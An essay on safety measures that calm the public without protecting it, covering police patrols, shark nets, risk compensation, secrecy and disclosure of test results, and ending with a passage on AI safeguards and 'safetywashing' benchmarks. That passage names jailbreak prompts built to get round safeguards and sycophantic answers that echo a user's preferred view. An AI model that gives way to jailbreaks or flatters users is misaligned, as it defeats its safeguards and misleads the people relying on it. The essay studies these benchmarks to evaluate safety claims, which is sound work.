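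The experiment was also better suited to finding large effects than small ones. It had only five beats at each level of patrol, and the published summary reports which differences were significant but not their size, so a reader cannot tell whether patrols might have reduced burglary by, say, a tenth. *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?* (Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) credits the study with a strong influence on assumptions about patrol for almost half a century, and reanalyses it using the original crime records. The experiment's summary warns against concluding that police do not matter. Officers still answered calls in every beat, and the experiment tested only routine patrols in marked cars, which people may notice far less than an officer on foot.

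Residents who did not notice that the patrols had gone had no reason to feel less safe, so it is risky to apply the result to cattle tests or shark nets, whose removal makes the news. Officials may be right that announcing the end of a measure will frighten people, even if the measure does nothing to reassure them while it operates. Much of the evidence that reassurance programmes reassure people comes from reactions to proposals to end them, and these reactions do not show whether a measure comforts people or whether they would merely object to losing it.

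Extra patrols also did not noticeably frighten Kansas City's residents, though some security analysts might have expected them to. A police car in a residential street may be too familiar to frighten people.

The experiment's practical benefit was to show how the department could use its officers' time. Officers had no calls to handle for about 60 percent of their time, and they spent as much of that free time on matters unrelated to police work as on patrolling. The chief concluded that officers could do other work in that time without endangering the public, and his department began trying more targeted patrols.

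The table below shows the evidence on the four programmes. "Indirect" means the evidence for reassurance comes from how officials or consumers behaved, not from a comparison of people's fear.

| Programme | Protection | Reassurance | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cattle testing, 2001–13 | 21 infected cattle found; none aged 20 months or less by March 2005 | Indirect: prefectures went on testing for consumers' sake after the subsidy for young cattle ended | 14.4 million tests |
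| Fukushima rice testing, every bag from 2012 | 114 bags over the limit in 2012–14, none from 2015 | Indirect: testing expanded after consumers lost trust in samples | About 30,000 machine hours a year |
| New South Wales shark nets | No difference between netted and un-netted beaches since the 2000s | Indirect: the premier paused removals after a death at a beach without a net | A$21.5 million in 2024–25 for the whole shark programme; dolphins and turtles killed |
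| Kansas City police patrols, 1972–73 | No significant difference in 69 comparisons of crimes that victims described | Significant differences in 5 of 60 comparisons of fear, with no consistent pattern across the two samples | About $2 billion a year for patrols across the United States |

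## How false reassurance can reduce safety

A safety measure that reassures people without protecting them can leave them in more danger than before. People who feel protected may take more risks. The measure may also use up money, staff or attention that a better one needed. Passing a safety check may make people more confident that there is no fault, even if the check could not have detected one. An official response may end public pressure for a solution before the problem is solved.

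### Taking more risk

Risk compensation is the tendency of people who feel better protected to take more risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure at a beach stops 5 percent of incidents per swim, but that people swim 8 percent more often because they trust it. Harm, as a share of its former level, is then:

*0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026*

If a measure prevents 5 percent of incidents per swim but people swim 8 percent more often, total harm rises by 2.6 percent even though each swim is safer. A 5.3 percent increase in swimming would be enough to cancel the benefit. If the measure prevented half of all incidents, people would have to swim twice as often to cancel it. Compensation is therefore most dangerous when a measure offers little protection but people trust it as much as an effective one.

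More harm does not always make people worse off, because someone who understands the risk may reasonably think the extra swims are worth it. People can end up worse off when they misjudge the risk. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, use this point to argue that making an object or a road less safe can sometimes benefit its users.

In their model, a person chooses her probability of harm, *p*. More risk gives her a better chance of some advantage, such as getting home sooner, but with diminishing returns. In their numerical example that chance is *α√p*, where *α* is higher in a safer environment, and her well-being is:

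*u = α√p − p*

She does best at *p = α²/4*, so she takes more risk when her surroundings are safer. If she judged risk correctly, she would always gain from safer surroundings. But in the model she underestimates risk, and her error grows sharply as the chance of harm she aims for approaches 12.5 percent. At *α* = 0.706, she aims for a 12.5 percent risk but runs 24.9 percent, and her well-being is 0.103. If a regulator makes her surroundings less safe by lowering *α* to 0.688, she aims for 11.8 percent and runs 13.9 percent. Her well-being rises to 0.117 because the smaller error more than makes up for the less safe surroundings.

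The effect appears only when *α* is between about 0.688 and 0.706. Outside that range, a small reduction in safety leaves her worse off, so the example proves that beneficial reductions are possible, but not that they are common. The economist Armen Alchian once suggested an extreme reduction in safety, a spear on every steering wheel pointing at the driver's heart. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz also cite a Dutch experiment in which removing the lines along the edges of roads apparently discouraged speeding.

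### How often people compensate

The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had taken enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit of American car safety standards. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, reports that later work proved his results wrong. Other studies do suggest that people respond to safety measures by taking more risk. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz cite research in which taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed other cars more closely and had no fewer accidents per hour.

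*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists with helmets take more risks. Eighteen did not support the idea, three gave mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same British laboratory, and neither observed cyclists riding more dangerously. In one, drivers passed closer to a cyclist when he wore a helmet. In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wearing an eye tracker mounted on a helmet took more risks in a computer task about inflating a balloon than people whose tracker was mounted on a baseball cap.

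The count makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Ten of the studies suggested that cyclists with helmets behave more safely, but this may be because careful people are more likely to wear one. Only three measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet. In two of these, regular wearers rode more slowly without their helmets. The experimenters took this as compensation, but the reviewers did not, because they define compensation as taking more risk after putting a helmet on. For a helmet law, however, the important group is people who do not usually wear one, and none of the three experiments found that a helmet made them ride faster.

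The evidence on face masks is also mixed. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed et al., 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask. Most of these experiments used a figure on a screen or in virtual reality, so participants could not be infected. In five of six field experiments, where infection was possible, people kept at least as much distance from someone in a mask as from someone without one.

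*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* reports a trial in rural Bangladesh that promoted masks in randomly chosen villages. In those villages 29.2 percent of people kept their distance from others, compared with 24.1 percent in the other villages. The campaign also told villagers why masks mattered, which may have made them more careful in general. A safety measure can therefore make people more careful if it reminds them of a danger rather than persuading them it has gone.

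Mask rules may have had more influence on whether people went out at all. Millest and colleagues found ten studies comparing places or periods with different rules. When masks were compulsory, people left home more in five studies and less in one, while four found no change. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) estimated that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and visited restaurants more. It could not determine whether this raised or lowered transmission, since the masks also gave some protection.

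Assuming that people will compensate for a safety measure by taking more risks can also cause harm. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, a Dutch study, points out that fears of false security may have delayed protective measures during the pandemic. Officials should not reject a measure that works because people might grow careless. Helmets and masks protect their wearers, so a little compensation still leaves most of the benefit. If a measure offers almost no protection, though, even a little compensation can leave people less safe.

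### Better measures that lose out

Displacement happens when a measure takes money, staff or attention from something that works better. According to Stewart and Mueller's 2008 figures, air marshals save five lives a year at an annual cost of $900 million. If the government could save lives elsewhere for $10 million each, the same money would save 90, so keeping the marshals would mean 85 more deaths a year. This holds only if officials would have spent the money that way, and nobody records what they would have done with it instead.

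Diversion of staff is easier to trace than diversion of attention. The Transportation Security Administration eventually moved its behaviour detection officers into ordinary screening, work they could have been doing all along. Japanese slaughterhouses went on pithing cattle for years while they tested calves for BSE, but that does not prove the government would have banned pithing sooner without the tests. A reassuring measure may even free officials to work on the real danger, if a frightened public would otherwise have taken up their time.

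One check can also lead people to skip another. In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had to check whether cement had sealed an oil well. According to *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a specialist team was waiting on the rig to run a further test of the cement. Those in charge followed a generic decision chart, relied on pressure tests alone and flew the team back to shore. The well blew out and 11 people died. The other test might also have missed the fault, but the chart did not account for local conditions that could have justified running it.

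### Checks that could not have found the fault

Rae and Alexander use the term probative blindness for a safety activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". An activity meets their definition if someone carries it out at a particular time, someone intends or believes that it will provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety do not change as a result. A skipped test does not qualify, and neither does a poster telling workers to wear gloves, because nobody expects the poster to reveal anything.

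Taken literally, the third condition would condemn a good inspection of a sound bridge, which also leaves everyone's beliefs as they were. Rae and Alexander avoid this by asking whether the activity was able to change beliefs. The way to apply their idea is therefore to ask, before the activity begins, what result would lower confidence, whether the activity could produce that result if the danger were real, and whether the people in charge would accept it. Their accident cases include failures of both kinds:

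| Activity | Result that should have lowered confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of new Boeing 787 batteries | An image of debris or wrinkled windings | The scanners' resolution was too low to show either |
| Pressure tests on the Deepwater Horizon | Rising pressure in the drill pipe | Pressure rose, but the crew explained it as a "bladder effect" |
| Estimate of damage to the space shuttle Columbia during its last flight | A prediction of dangerous damage | The software predicted it, but engineers considered the software too cautious |
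| Early audits of an Australian home insulation programme | Unsafe work in a roof | Auditors mostly checked paperwork for fraud |

The Boeing 787's batteries show how repeated reviews can raise confidence without adding evidence. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably. It drove a nail through a cell in the only documented test of its kind and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. The test used a development version of the battery and did not reach the battery's maximum operating temperature. The contractor Thales used GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the federal regulator reviewed Boeing's. None of them discovered the problem, and in January 2013 two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours.

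In the Columbia case, some engineers were uneasy about their own estimate, but little of that doubt reached managers along with the conclusion. Managers also expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, whereas a safety review would normally require proof that it was safe. Rae and Alexander think blindness is more likely in such conditions, where people already believe a system is safe, see finding nothing as a success, or lack the time or money to fix what they find.

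They drew these conclusions in hindsight from four disasters and did not compare them with similar projects that ended well, so they present the causes as hypotheses. For ordinary operations, they suggest counting how often safety activities lead to a change in a design or procedure. A low count is a warning, but it could also mean that the design is good. Planting a known fault, as covert testers do at airports, would show more directly whether a safety activity can find faults. If GS Yuasa had put a battery with wrinkled windings through its own scanner, it would have learned that the scans could not detect the wrinkles.

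### Symbolic responses

An official response can also reduce safety by satisfying the people who were demanding a better one. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that laws and agencies often give a large, unorganised public symbols while small, organised groups get the practical benefits. Worried citizens see a new regulator and conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem. They calm down and stop pressing for action, a response Edelman called "quiescence", while the regulated companies follow the details closely and make sure that little changes.

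His account explains why a weak measure can be worse than none, since it can calm public anger that might otherwise have forced officials to adopt a strong one. But public anger may also fade because the problem has shrunk or the news has moved on. To establish that a response was merely symbolic, a researcher would need to show that public pressure fell after it but the harm did not. A weak law can also help campaigners later by giving them a promise to hold the government to.

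The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal procedures partly because outsiders regard them as proper, which brings the organisations legitimacy and funding. Following the procedures strictly might interfere with the work, so organisations let the work differ from the procedures and avoid inspecting it too closely, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

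The Australian insulation programme fits Rae and Alexander's description of false reassurance. The government began subsidising home insulation in 2009, and four installers died, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil insulation with metal staples. According to Rae and Alexander, the department running the programme had hired consultants to help identify the risks. The consultants later said that they had only run the process and that the department was supposed to know the risks. The department said it had hired them as experts. Early discussions had covered training and workplace safety, but the final list of risks left them out. The minister nevertheless heard that there had been a "comprehensive risk assessment".

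Decoupling paperwork from practice does not always make people less safe. Workers who ignore a useless form and do the job carefully may be safer than workers who spend the day filling it in. The danger comes when decision-makers believe the form describes the work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call such paperwork "paper safety" and warn that safety cases for AI systems could become another example.

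### When the harm outweighs the calm

Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of calm depends partly on how serious the danger is. Suppose that a town of 1,000 people faces a danger that kills one resident every ten years, and that a reassuring measure raises the harm by 2.6 percent, as at the beach. That is 0.0026 extra deaths a year, or $26,000 a year at $10 million per death. If a day free of fear is worth $5, then leaving aside running costs, the measure is worthwhile if it spares each resident more than 5.2 anxious days a year. If the danger kills one resident every year, the measure has to spare each resident more than 52 anxious days a year.

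The effect of reassurance on safety also depends on what people do once they feel safe. Airline passengers cannot make a flight more dangerous by trusting the checkpoint, and those who would otherwise have driven, as many did after September 2001, are safer flying. Swimmers who trust a shark net can swim more often or further out, which increases their exposure to sharks. In Happyville, residents can drink the water freely because it is harmless. A reassuring measure is therefore most likely to do net good when the danger is small, the measure is cheap and fear is driving people towards something worse.

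False reassurance is most likely to do net harm when it reassures the people responsible for finding and fixing the danger. A nervous passenger who calms down feels better and usually loses no protection, but an engineer or official who calms down may stop looking for problems. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle from outside sources. Nobody passed the request on, and the managers, who had said before the analysis began that the foam strike posed no safety issue, approved the landing.

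## Whether a reassuring measure can be run honestly

Officials could prevent some of the harm of false reassurance by telling people how little a measure protects them. Swimmers who know that sharks can get around the nets have less reason to swim far out. But candour might also end the calm, so that officials would have to choose between an honest measure and one that works. The full argument has four premises:

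1. The measure calms people only because they believe that it protects them.
2. That belief is false, or nobody has good evidence for it.
3. If officials disclosed this, people would lose the belief and the calm with it.
4. A policy that works only while officials conceal the truth about it is wrong.

The argument fits Happyville's fake treatment plant, an empty building that would calm residents only until somebody looked inside, but real measures rarely fit all four premises as well.

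### The publicity condition

People who think such concealment is wrong often appeal to the publicity condition, which requires that a public policy remain workable and acceptable once people know the real reasons for it. Immanuel Kant gave an early version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses his example of a large state that wants to annex a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced its principle, the smaller states would unite and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the plan is unjust.

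But a plan that fails when announced is not always unjust. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find nobody there. Conversely, a state too powerful for anyone to resist could announce an unjust annexation and still carry it out. The philosopher David Luban suggests that failure counts against a policy only if it happens at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. Gangsters who hide from a raid have no such reasons. Happyville's residents would have good reason to object to the fake plant, because they wanted their water treated and the plant would be only a pump.

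The result also depends on how broad the principle is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical courts that aim at peace but let people think they aim at justice, because people then accept their rulings more readily. Announcing this could defeat the purpose. Yet officials could safely announce a broader principle, that they may sometimes pursue one legitimate goal while letting people think they are pursuing another. Similarly, a government could admit that some of its security measures are mainly for show but refuse to say which. That would not help a passenger decide how far to trust a particular checkpoint, so a fair test has to address the specific reassurance measure.

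John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People choosing principles for their society were to assume that everyone would know them, and Rawls wanted this shared knowledge to have good effects. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) distinguishes his condition from two weaker ones. The weakest rules out a moral theory only if the theory could require everyone not to believe it. A stricter version rules out a theory that could require even some people not to believe it. Rawls's condition also requires that people be able to acknowledge the theory openly to one another. By analogy, a measure that officials understand but the public must not understand would satisfy only the weakest condition. But Rawls was writing about principles of justice, so someone could accept his condition and still allow a government an occasional undisclosed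 measure.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. He added that utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness they produce, should keep this opinion fairly secret too. He compared lying with celibacy, since either would be disastrous if everyone practised it. Society can openly permit celibacy because most people will still want to marry. But he thought useful lies had to stay secret, because people would lose their reluctance to lie if society openly permitted them.

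Bernard Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, called this "Government House utilitarianism", comparing Sidgwick's enlightened few to colonial administrators who did not share their governing principles with the people they ruled. He also thought it puts the utilitarian in conflict with herself, because she must justify her deepest commitments from a detached standpoint that she cannot maintain while living by them.

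Other philosophers still disagree about this. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick and argue that people can accept a theory based on consequences while disapproving of some of its implications. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, replies that moral rules must be suitable for teaching to everyone and for justifying our behaviour to others. Eggleston rejects the publicity condition because he thinks it assumes what its defenders need to prove and demands too much of a moral theory.

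An official who agrees with Sidgwick still has to consider the chance of discovery. Suppose Happyville's fake plant provides $500,000 worth of calm a year, with a 20 percent chance each year that someone exposes it. On average it will last five years and provide $2.5 million worth of calm, before subtracting its running costs. If residents then ignore a true warning about another danger, people may die as a result. At $10 million per death, a 25 percent chance of one extra death would cancel the whole benefit. A public programme is also hard to keep secret, because contractors, staff and auditors all see parts of it. Newspapers found out, for example, that the airport soldiers' rifles were unloaded.

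### Placebos given openly

Medical trials have tested whether people must believe something false to feel better. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome to take placebo pills for three weeks or to have no treatment but similar contact with staff. They told the patients that the pills were inert, like sugar pills, but that placebos had improved symptoms in earlier studies. At the end, 59 percent of the people taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35 percent of the others. On a seven-point scale where 4 means no change, the two groups averaged 5.0 and 3.9, respectively.

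A larger trial by Anthony Lembo and colleagues (2021), *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome*, tested whether concealment makes a placebo more effective. It compared placebos that patients knew were placebos with ones they thought might be peppermint oil. On a 500-point scale, symptoms fell by 91 points with the open placebo, 100 with the concealed one and 52 with no pills. The difference between the two placebos was small enough to be due to chance.

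Open placebos have a modest benefit across many conditions. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Johannes Fendel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.35 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 for objective ones. It was 0.47 for patients, as opposed to healthy volunteers. A 2021 review of about a dozen trials with patients had found 0.72, so the early results were probably too optimistic. Participants also knew whether they were taking pills, and some may have reported improvement because they thought the researchers expected it.

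The trials in which patients knowingly took placebos make it less plausible that people always stop feeling reassured once they are told a measure doesn't work. But the researchers told those patients only that the pills had no active ingredient, and added that such pills can help. A patient who takes a placebo for discomfort wants to feel better, and may do so. An airline passenger wants to arrive alive as well as feel calm. If officials told her that a checkpoint cannot stop a bomb but that most passengers find it soothing, she would learn that it fails at what she cares about most.

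Open placebos are a better guide when the danger is already small but people are still afraid. A nervous flyer may know that flying is safe and still feel calmer when she sees a soldier. Her calm does not depend on a false belief about the soldier, so an honest notice might leave much of it intact. Nobody can tell how much from the open-placebo trials, which tested pills and mostly lasted a few weeks.

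### Being safe and knowing why

The argument against honest reassurance also conflates the belief that one is safe with the belief that the measure is the reason. A customer buying sealed painkillers may be right to think they are safe but wrong to think the seal is the main reason. Telling her that a determined poisoner could defeat the seal would correct her view of the packaging. If she also learned how rare poisoning is, she could still believe, correctly, that her medicine is safe.

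Disclosure can also fail to change what people believe, as the Director's assurances failed in Happyville. If he builds a real treatment plant, he can openly say that he thinks it is unnecessary and is building it because residents want it. They will still disagree with him about the water, but they will stop worrying because they know the plant removes the substance. A fake plant would reassure them only if he hid that it was fake, because even residents who distrust him would agree that an empty building cannot treat water.

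Officials can also disclose why they adopted a measure without disclosing how well it works. American officials said openly that they had put soldiers in airports partly to reassure the public, but some states would not say whether the soldiers' weapons were loaded. A passenger who knew the soldiers were there partly for reassurance might still not know how much protection they gave her.

### What candour does to trust

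Admitting a measure's limits could make people distrust both the measure and the officials who run it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested a mild form of this honesty in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, some participants saw only a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and most of the loss came from the verbal version. An agency that is unsure how often its scanners miss a weapon would therefore do better to publish a range than a vague warning.

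In experiments for *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine or specific ones that disclosed its good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine, but it increased their trust in health authorities and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it left them with less trust.

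Overconfident reassurance can also do damage when people later hear something that contradicts it. In *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well Covid vaccines worked, which either sounded certain or acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information about the vaccines. Trust in the government and intention to be vaccinated fell more among people who had seen the confident version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations in each case.

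These experiments support candour about measures that work imperfectly. They are weaker evidence about measures that do not work at all, because the vaccines did protect people, and learning about a side effect is different from learning that a treatment is useless. The experiments also measured people's reactions soon after they read a short text. A government that admitted its shark nets were ineffective would face months of news coverage, and perhaps a fatal attack, before anyone could tell how the admission had affected public trust.

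### Secrecy and self-rule

Even if a measure depends on concealment, citizens might have authorised the concealment. The philosopher David McCabe defends this possibility for national security, according to a summary by Colgate University. Under his "model of entrusted authority", citizens let their leaders act for them without approving each decision. A government planning a covert hostage rescue may keep the plan secret, and may even lie to a reporter who asks about it, because citizens want the hostages back and the truth would help enemies.

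McCabe accepts deception only under strict conditions. The action must substantially advance an important goal and be permissible in itself, the deception must be vital to its success, and citizens must not have shown clear opposition to it. He rejects deception for personal gain, to hide acts that violate the nation's self-image, or to avoid citizens' objections. He also rejects fearmongering, because it tricks citizens into adopting a goal they would not otherwise have.

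McCabe's argument can justify hiding details from attackers, but it gives little support to calming citizens with a falsehood. A reassurance measure might seem to meet its conditions, since people want to be calm and concealment may be vital to calming them. McCabe imagines a medical treatment that works only if patients misunderstand why it helps, and admits that intuitions about it are divided. In a covert rescue, however, officials want to fool the kidnappers, and citizens believe the lie too because officials cannot tell them the truth without telling the kidnappers. Happyville's fake plant is meant to deceive only the residents, and it makes them drop a demand for real treatment that they would otherwise press.

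Political philosophers also dispute whether a government's need for secrecy gives it the authority to keep secrets. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that it does not, because officials can always claim that a new threat requires more secrecy than the last. In one of her examples, the British government used a veto that the law reserves for exceptional circumstances to withhold minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, warned that if ministers kept using the veto, the public would always have to wait at least 30 years to see the most significant minutes. Mokrosinska accepts that citizens may later be glad that officials kept a particular secret, but does not think this gives officials authority in advance.

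The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson propose a compromise in which officials admit they are keeping a secret and explain why, so that citizens can debate whether it is necessary. Thompson grants that officials may reveal too little for citizens to give valid approval, and sometimes even the explanation would give the secret away. Mokrosinska argues that a secret can have democratic authority only if citizens know it exists, however necessary officials think it is. She calls such secrets shallow. A secret is deep if citizens do not know there is anything to ask about, as with the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

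The results of the Transportation Security Administration's covert tests are a shallow secret, because the public can know that TSA runs the tests and classifies the results, and Congress can demand to see them. If officials privately knew that a checkpoint was useless and kept it open to calm passengers, that would be a deep secret, because passengers would have no reason to ask about it. Officials therefore have a weaker case for concealing the purpose of a reassurance measure than for concealing the details of a security test.

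### Why agencies withhold test results

Agencies can have several reasons for withholding test results, and they justify different amounts of secrecy.

If a report names a scanner that misses a particular kind of bomb, an attacker learns what to carry and where. That is a good reason to withhold such operational details until the agency has fixed the weakness, as with the classified finding about shoe screening, but it doesn't justify withholding the total number of tests or the fact that the agency found a problem.

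Publishing even an overall failure rate may weaken deterrence. An attacker might go ahead only if he thinks his chance of success is better than even. Suppose he believes that a checkpoint catches 70 percent of weapons, but it really catches 40 percent. If the agency publishes the true figure, he learns that his chance is 60 percent rather than 30 percent, and he attacks. Publishing a better result than he expected would strengthen deterrence, but if the agency publishes only good results, attackers may suspect bad ones when it publishes nothing. Classifying all results avoids this problem, but then the public cannot tell a good checkpoint from a bad one.

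Luban's suggestion explains why bluffing criminals is easier to justify than bluffing the public. A shopkeeper who puts up a dummy camera to deter thieves would lose the benefit by telling everyone it was fake, but only because thieves would take advantage. If a landlord puts one up to calm his tenants, telling them would remove the benefit because they could reasonably ask for a real camera. A landlord with both motives could tell only his tenants, in private, although the more of them he tells, the more likely a thief is to hear of it.

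Avoiding embarrassment does not justify secrecy, but officials can easily claim one of the other reasons instead. Mokrosinska cites the legal scholar Mark Fenster, who found that the WikiLeaks and Snowden disclosures did not support the American government's claims that the information had needed to stay secret. Embarrassment is a likely motive if an agency publishes flattering results but classifies bad ones, keeps a weakness secret after repairing it, or refuses to show its results even to cleared auditors. These signs are not conclusive, because a bad result may also be the one most useful to attackers.

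Public alarm can itself cause harm. American bank regulators have kept examination reports confidential partly because they feared that people would misunderstand the reports and that the banks would suffer. The fear is reasonable, because even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors withdraw their money at once. But a regulator that missed a bank's problems could give the same reason to hide its failure, so someone independent needs to check when regulators use it.

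### Publishing results without operational detail

An agency can often publish a combined result without revealing where its weaknesses are. Suppose that testers got a quarter of their items through in TSA's 12,000 or so covert tests a year. If the tests resembled a random sample, the margin of error (at 95 percent confidence) on the national miss rate would be:

*1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 0.008*

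The agency could therefore report a miss rate of 25 percent, give or take 0.8 percentage points. If it divided the same tests equally among 430 airports, each airport would get about 28 tests, and its miss rate would have a margin of error of 16 points. The national figure would be far more precise and would not point attackers towards any particular airport.

Outside analysts could also use the figure in their break-even calculations instead of guessing it. The agency could combine results across weapon types and airports, publish them a year late, and describe a specific weakness only after fixing it. The agency would need outside testers, rather than local staff, to make the figure credible.

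Combining results does not remove the risk to deterrence, because a bad national figure may still encourage attackers. If the agency can show that this risk is serious, it could publish a broad band, such as "more than half", or let independent auditors see the exact figure and say publicly whether it supports the agency's claims. The public could debate in advance the rules for withholding results, including who decides and how long they can be withheld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that when American agencies refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, the refusal can be compatible with publicity if the public has discussed the permitted grounds and someone checks how officials use them.

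### Which measures survive disclosure

One way to find out whether a measure depends on concealment is to write the notice an honest official would have to post beside it, stating what the measure does, how good the evidence is and how large the danger is. The last column below gives judgements, not measurements, of how people would react.

| Measure | What the notice would have to admit | Likely effect on calm |
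|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant medicine packaging | A determined poisoner can defeat the seal | Small, because poisoning is rare |
| Fukushima's rice tests in 2014 | Only two of about 11 million bags failed, so testing every bag adds little | Small, because the result is good news |
| Shark nets | Sharks can swim around them, and a study found no difference between netted and un-netted beaches since the 2000s | Moderate, because bites are rare but many swimmers may think the nets close off the beach |
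| Airport soldiers with unloaded rifles | The soldiers cannot fire immediately | Unknown, and attackers would read the notice too |
| Real treatment plant in Happyville | Officials believe the water was already harmless | None, because residents already know this and disagree |
| Fake treatment plant in Happyville | It does not treat the water | Calm ends |

Measures that correct an exaggerated fear have a good chance of surviving disclosure, because the truth about the danger is itself reassuring. Measures that protect people only a little also survive if officials claim no more for them than the evidence supports. The head of surf lifesaving in New South Wales said publicly that shark nets do not fully protect swimmers, and the state kept them. An untested measure can also survive if officials say they do not know whether it works and are trying to find out.

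If a measure barely reduces a serious danger, an honest notice should make people less calm. They may then stay out of the water, choose another route or demand a better measure. Concealing the facts to keep them calm would take those choices away.

Where the fear is exaggerated, most of the reassurance may come from the notice. Customers who know how rare poisoning is might worry no more about an unsealed bottle than a sealed one. The seal could still be worth its cost if it stops careless poisoners, but that would justify it as protection rather than reassurance.

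## What AI safeguards and safety tests have been shown to do

Artificial intelligence companies also ask the public to trust protective measures that few people can check. Most of these measures concern language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. A safeguard is a technical measure or process meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. For example, a company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a second program, called a filter, that blocks harmful questions and answers. Companies also test their models. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to score and compare models. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave.

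A filter can prevent harm directly, but only harm that would have happened without it counts as prevented. A test prevents harm only if it measures what it is named for and someone acts on the result.

### Two kinds of safetywashing

The word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", has two meanings. It can mean that a company overstates its concern for safety, for example by publicising a safety team that has little power. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. They blame public relations, researchers' need for grants, and a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

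A company's staff may care a great deal about safety and sincerely report progress on it, using a benchmark whose scores rise whenever models become more capable in general. A company that hires a safety team for publicity may still build an effective filter.

### Comparing safety scores with general ability

To find out which safety benchmarks mostly track general ability, Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. A model's score is:

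*capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂*

where each *z* is its rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' results.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which without ties is:

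*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)*

for *n* models. If four models have the same order in both rankings, the correlation is 100 percent. If the middle two change places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent. Reversing the whole order gives −100 percent.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
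| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; researchers use it in work on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
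| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

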